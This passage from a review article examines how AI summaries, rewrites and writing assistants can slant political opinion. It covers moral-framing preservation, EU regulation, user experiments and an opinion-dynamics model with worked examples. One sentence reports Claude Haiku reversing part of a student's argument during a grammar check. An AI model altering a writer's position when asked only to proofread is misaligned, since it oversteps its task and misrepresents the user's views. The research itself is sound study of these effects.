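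Many of the methods also made summaries favor the beginning of a review. Alessa and colleagues counted how often a summary was clearly more similar to the beginning of a review than to the middle. Telling the larger Llama model to preserve sentiment and cover the whole text raised the share of such summaries from 7.0% to 22.9%. Across the three models, only one of the 45 combinations of model and method reduced this share for reviews. If a review begins with praise and turns to complaints later, a summary that concentrates on the beginning can be too positive even if it rewords each sentence fairly.

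### Keeping the moral words

A more specific instruction can work better. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) wanted summaries to keep a news article's moral judgments, including words that present an action as cruel or unfair. In their example, environmental groups strongly condemned a US climate plan in a 2002 article. Summarizing this only as "criticized" is accurate but loses the force of what the groups said.

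The researchers used a collection of 400 articles in which people had marked the morally loaded words. They tested five prompts on 60 of the articles with three models, asking for summaries of up to 200 words. These are the results for Llama 3 70B, the model with the best overall quality:

| Instruction | Marked words kept | Factual consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the article | 5.85 | 3.76 |
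| Preserve its moral framing | 6.49 | 3.45 |
| List the moral words, then keep as many as possible | 7.31 | 3.77 |
| Keep words chosen by a trained classifier | 8.75 | 3.70 |
| Keep words marked by people | 10.02 | 3.72 |

The general request to preserve moral framing kept few additional words and lowered the consistency score the most. Giving the model a list of words kept many more and barely lowered the score. Having people mark every article would be impractical for a browser, but the classifier gave much of the same benefit. It was also about twice as good as the models at finding the words people had marked.

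Crowd workers highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated how well each summary preserved them, from 1 to 5. Ordinary summaries averaged 3.15, and those based on the words marked by people averaged 3.33. The 0.18-point difference was statistically significant, but small given that the second group kept 71% more marked words. Summaries based on the classifier's list were rated about as highly as those based on the human one.

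A summary can keep a writer's loaded words and still lose the writer's position. The invented summary about fixing the rent cap, for example, kept the word "reckless" but not the writer's position. Liscio and colleagues also warn that their approach can add moral framing to neutral parts of an article.

### Letting the model change less

Another remedy is to give the model a smaller task. In July 2026, LinkedIn announced that it was replacing its button for enhancing posts with a proofreading tool (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). The company's product chief said the new tool "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice" (Engadget, *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*). LinkedIn made the change as part of a campaign against low-quality AI content, not because of evidence about political slant.

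Proofreading should leave less room for slant, since correcting punctuation doesn't change a writer's position. But a tool labeled as a proofreader can still change what a text argues, as when Claude Haiku reversed part of a student's argument during a grammar check.

A stricter tool could show each correction separately and let the user accept or reject it. It could also block changes to words such as "not", "might" and "most" unless the user approves them. This would not help with summaries, but it would let people correct their spelling without comparing two whole texts.

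### What EU law requires

Companies may have little legal obligation to make any of these changes. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the European Union's two main laws in this area, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, leave political slant in edited text largely unregulated.

The AI Act, whose requirements take effect in stages, obliges developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. It is unclear whether they must test for a tendency to shift other people's opinions. Developers of the largest models (trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations) must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The researchers doubt that a slanted rewrite would count as one, because the Act's examples are more serious, such as illegal or discriminatory content.

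The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems meant to influence elections or how people vote. Those rules probably would not cover a button that improves posts, because it has a different purpose, even if it did influence voters. The Act also requires some publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Even if a summary were labelled as AI-generated, readers would not learn from the label which way it leaned.

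The Digital Services Act looks more promising. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to public debate and elections, to undergo independent audits, and to give approved researchers access to data. A feature that consistently slanted millions of posts in the same direction could arguably fall under these rules, but Tsirtsis and colleagues think a court might not agree without evidence that the slant changes public debate or votes.

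They also doubt that the EU would enforce the rules against large American companies. The EU did fine X €120 million in 2025 for breaching the Digital Services Act. But a regulator would first have to decide which standard of neutrality a summary or rewrite should meet. Requiring companies to publish their instructions and test results would avoid much of that problem and let researchers repeat the Grok audit on other products.

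## From slanted texts to changed opinions

Showing that slanted rewrites harm public debate requires evidence that a model's outputs are slanted, that people who read or use them change their minds, and that public opinion shifts as a result. Each claim needs separate evidence because readers may ignore a slanted summary, and if some people do change their minds, others may change theirs in the opposite direction.

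Researchers can test whether a model's outputs lean one way without recruiting readers, by giving it balanced sources and measuring the direction and size of each output's shift from its source. To show that slanted outputs change people's opinions, they need to randomly assign people to read slanted or faithful outputs and then compare the two groups' opinions. The purchase experiment with product reviews had no group that read faithful summaries.

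To show that the tool changes public opinion, researchers need to poll communities with and without it for long enough that people can influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform, because their own evidence about populations comes from a mathematical model.

### Summaries of online discussions

In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) tested whether a summary of an online discussion changes what readers think about its topic. The 144 US participants read simulated Reddit threads on political topics. GPT-4.5 wrote the comments for six threads, some civil and some toxic, in which the commenters held strong opinions for or against the topic.

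The researchers compared two kinds of AI summary, which readers saw before the comments. One gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other described the discussion in words. The percentages made readers conform to the majority more than the comments alone did. The written summaries made polarized threads seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. Neither kind of summary affected how willing people were to join the discussion, though the tone of the thread did.

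Seeing an accurate percentage moved people's opinions toward the majority, even though the figure had no slant. A change of opinion therefore does not prove that a summary misrepresented anything. The result also complicates the advice to begin a summary of public comments with the number of people who support each side, because the count adds pressure to agree with the larger group.

It is also unclear which readers Govers and colleagues should count as misled. Someone who changed their mind less after a written summary may have underestimated the size of the majority, but may also have paid more attention to the arguments. The study used artificial threads and a fixed reading time. On a real platform, people know some of the commenters and see the same topic many times.

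### Search summaries and rewritten news

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested slant more directly by varying the summary's position. Participants saw search results on four debated topics, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intended behavior and policy support closer to its position than people who saw none did.

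A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but its position had no such effect on intended behavior or policy support. Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage for product summaries that people saw before the reviews.

The researchers chose the slant of these summaries, so the experiment shows what a one-sided summary can do, not what search engines do now. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study closer to ordinary use. Chatbots answered neutral questions about history with accurate summaries, which still slightly shifted readers' social and political opinions.

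Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, studied how readers judge news articles rewritten by language models. The models rewrote real articles, such as a report on emergency managers who no longer counted on help from the US disaster agency, with either neutral or extreme sentiment and either balanced or one-sided framing. Each of the four combinations had 45 readers, and another 45 people read the original.

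Extreme sentiment increased readers' negative emotions and made the articles seem less trustworthy, even when the framing was balanced. When a balanced article used extreme language, readers saw more bias in it, which the researchers link to the hostile media effect.

The paper is inconsistent about which feature mattered more. Its abstract emphasizes sentiment, but its introduction describes the changes from sentiment as minimal and says that framing influenced perceived bias more. The groups were also small. A comparison of two groups of 45 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

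Readers trusted the articles slightly more after learning that a language model had modified them. But they were shown the original article at the same time, which may have reassured them. The experiment mainly measured readers' impressions of the articles, so it provides little evidence about whether a slanted rewrite changes readers' political opinions.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

A writing tool can also influence the person using it. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

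Participants who had a favorable or critical assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in a sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects on survey answers were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

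Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. People who finished in under 160 seconds were the most affected, but those who took four to six minutes also moved toward the model's side. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Few noticed the slant. Even when the suggestions opposed their own opinion, only 30% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

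The assistant was far more one-sided than an ordinary editing tool. Raters judged that 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. To get this result, Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a hidden reminder before the writer's latest sentence, because GPT-3's suggestions otherwise tended to agree with writers who argued strongly for the other side. They also chose a topic on which few people have fixed opinions, and they did not measure opinions before the task.

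*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, addressed some of these weaknesses in two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, GPT-3.5 suggested arguments for standardized testing, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone.

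Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so new information can't explain the whole effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a biased GPT-4 assistant moved toward its position, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that neither helped.

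These experiments are good evidence that a strongly biased assistant can change what its users think, at least for a few minutes. They did not test whether the change lasts, or whether a tool with a small, unintended slant affects its users at all.

### How a lean could spread

Even a small lean might matter if many people read one another's edited posts. To study this, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone in it has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor). At each step, people combine the opinion they started with and the opinions they see their neighbors express, where a neighbor is anyone who influences them:

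new opinion = *λ* × starting opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average of neighbors' posts

The weight *λ* is a person's *stubbornness*. Someone with a stubbornness of 1 would never change their opinion, and someone with a stubbornness of 0 would adopt the average of the posts.

Without AI, a post expresses its writer's opinion exactly. With AI, an opinion *x* becomes a post that scores *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*, where *v* is the neutral point and *m* is the fraction of the opinion's distance from *v* that remains after editing. The AI changes the post that neighbors see but leaves the writer's own opinion unchanged. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and always holds the opinion *v*.

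Suppose the people in a city have an average opinion of 0.5 on the rent cap and a stubbornness of 0.3. The AI has an *m* of 0.8 and a neutral point of 0.7, on the pro-cap side. The edited posts then average 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.54, so the one-off lean is 0.04.

Readers give these posts 70% of the weight, which raises the average opinion by 0.7 × 0.04, or 0.028. They now write slightly more favorable posts, and the AI edits those too:

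| Step | Average opinion | Average of the edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.582 |
| Eventually | 0.564 | 0.591 |

Each rise in opinion is 56% of the previous one (0.7 × 0.8), so the rises shrink and opinion settles. The total is

final shift = one-off lean × (1 − *λ*) / (1 − *m*(1 − *λ*))

The multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.59, and the final shift is 0.04 × 1.59, or about 0.064.

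The table also shows why researchers can't measure public opinion from edited posts. The posts end up 0.091 above the original average, but opinion has risen by only 0.064, and the other 0.027 comes from the AI's latest round of editing.

### When the multiplier is large

A network does not always amplify a lean. When *m* is 0.8, the multiplier is above 1 only if stubbornness is below about 0.44. In the example, a stubbornness of 0.5 would give a final shift of 0.033, which is less than the one-off lean, while a stubbornness of 0.1 would give a shift of 0.129.

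A large multiplier can also go with a small effect. If the AI edited more gently, with an *m* of 0.95, the multiplier would rise to 2.1, but the one-off lean would be only 0.01, so opinion would move by 0.021.

The formula holds only if everyone is equally stubborn and has all their posts edited in the same way. Each person must also have as much influence on others as others have on them. Friends who influence each other equally meet this condition, but a celebrity with a million followers does not. If influence is unbalanced, the average opinion can move toward the opinions of the most influential people even without AI.

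Experiments and real-world data support the basic Friedkin-Johnsen model, but nobody has tested the AI version on real people. The result also depends heavily on the stubbornness value of 0.3, which is an assumption.

### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped some of these conditions in simulations. They used the actual connections among 81,306 Twitter users, 4,039 Facebook users and 107,614 Google Plus users, but invented the users' opinions. They replaced the straight line with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's edits of real texts.

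In the main setting for Twitter, 40% of users started out in favor, with opinions around 0.75, and the others started around 0.25. Stubbornness averaged 0.3. The average opinion on abortion stayed unfavorable when nobody used AI and became more favorable as more people used it. Opinions tended to shift more on topics where the model leaned more.

The researchers then varied users' stubbornness and the share who started out in favor, with 60% of users on AI. Across these settings, the final shift in opinion on abortion was at most 8.9 times the one-off lean, though this maximum is not a typical result. If the one-off lean were 0.01, multiplying it by 8.9 would still move the average by less than a tenth of the scale. In absolute terms, the shift was largest when users were almost evenly divided and the AI favored the smaller side.

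The simulations make strong assumptions about who uses AI and how readers respond:

- A random group of users adopts the AI at the start, and nobody joins or leaves it.
- Adopters let the AI edit every post and publish whatever it returns.
- Readers take each post as the writer's real opinion and don't trust it less because AI may have edited it.
- Users keep following the same people, however much they disagree.
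- Nothing else, such as a court ruling or a news story, changes anyone's opinion.

Several of these assumptions probably make the estimated effect too large. People who learn that a button changes their argument may stop using it, and readers may come to distrust polished posts. But the model leaves out any effect of the edited text on its own writer, and the experiments with writing assistants suggest this could add to the shift.

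In another simulation, people used AI less when their opinions were stronger and became less stubborn when their neighbors disagreed with them. Opinion still moved in the direction of the AI's lean and, oddly, moved further when strong opinions reduced AI use more. The published averages for this version have no matching runs without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the AI caused.

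### Could compression help public debate?

The same model also applies to an AI that compresses opinions without favoring a side. Suppose supporters of the rent cap average 0.7 and opponents 0.3, and each camp reads only its own posts. Without AI, the averages stay the same. If an AI with a neutral point of 0.5 edits every post, with *m* at 0.8 and stubbornness at 0.3 as before, the camps settle at about 0.64 and 0.36, which shrinks the gap between them by about a third.

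Some people would welcome this, because less extreme camps may find it easier to compromise and calmer language may keep more people in the discussion. An article excerpted by The Living Library reports that, on average, conversations with chatbots move hardline partisans on both sides away from extreme beliefs. Khatiwada and colleagues found that extreme sentiment reduces trust, which also favors a calmer tone.

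The evidence that calmer summaries produce better debate is mixed. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with AI summaries on simulated social media. The summaries improved the quality of users' comments without systematically making the comments more toxic, but users took part less. The comments could also have improved because users were better informed, whether or not their opinions became milder.

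The case against compression is that it hides how strongly people feel. In the example, the two camps move closer without hearing each other's arguments. Opponents of the cap underestimate how strongly their fellow opponents object to it, and supporters underestimate how strongly their own side favors it, so people would be compromising on the basis of false information about their allies.

Decision-makers also need to know how strongly people feel. If most residents mildly like a policy but a few would lose their homes because of it, summaries of their letters might describe "some benefits" and "some concerns". A council reading those summaries could reasonably side with the larger group.

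AI can already make it harder to tell which writers feel sure. Röttger and colleagues found that AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points out of 100 for writers who had seemed unconfident without it, but by only 2.6 points for those who had seemed confident. Regression to the mean may account for part of this difference, but the overall spread of the ratings also narrowed. The shift was toward sounding confident rather than moderate, but it also hid differences between people.

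Much of the disagreement disappears if hostility and position can change separately. An editor can, for example, remove an insult but keep the demand that came with it. The writers in that study seemed less angry but more extreme when they wrote with AI.

Anger can be informative too, and Röttger and colleagues warn that changes in emotional tone could weaken efforts to organize around real grievances. A summary can preserve that information in calm words, by reporting that the columnist is furious with the mayor and wants the rent cap repealed this spring.
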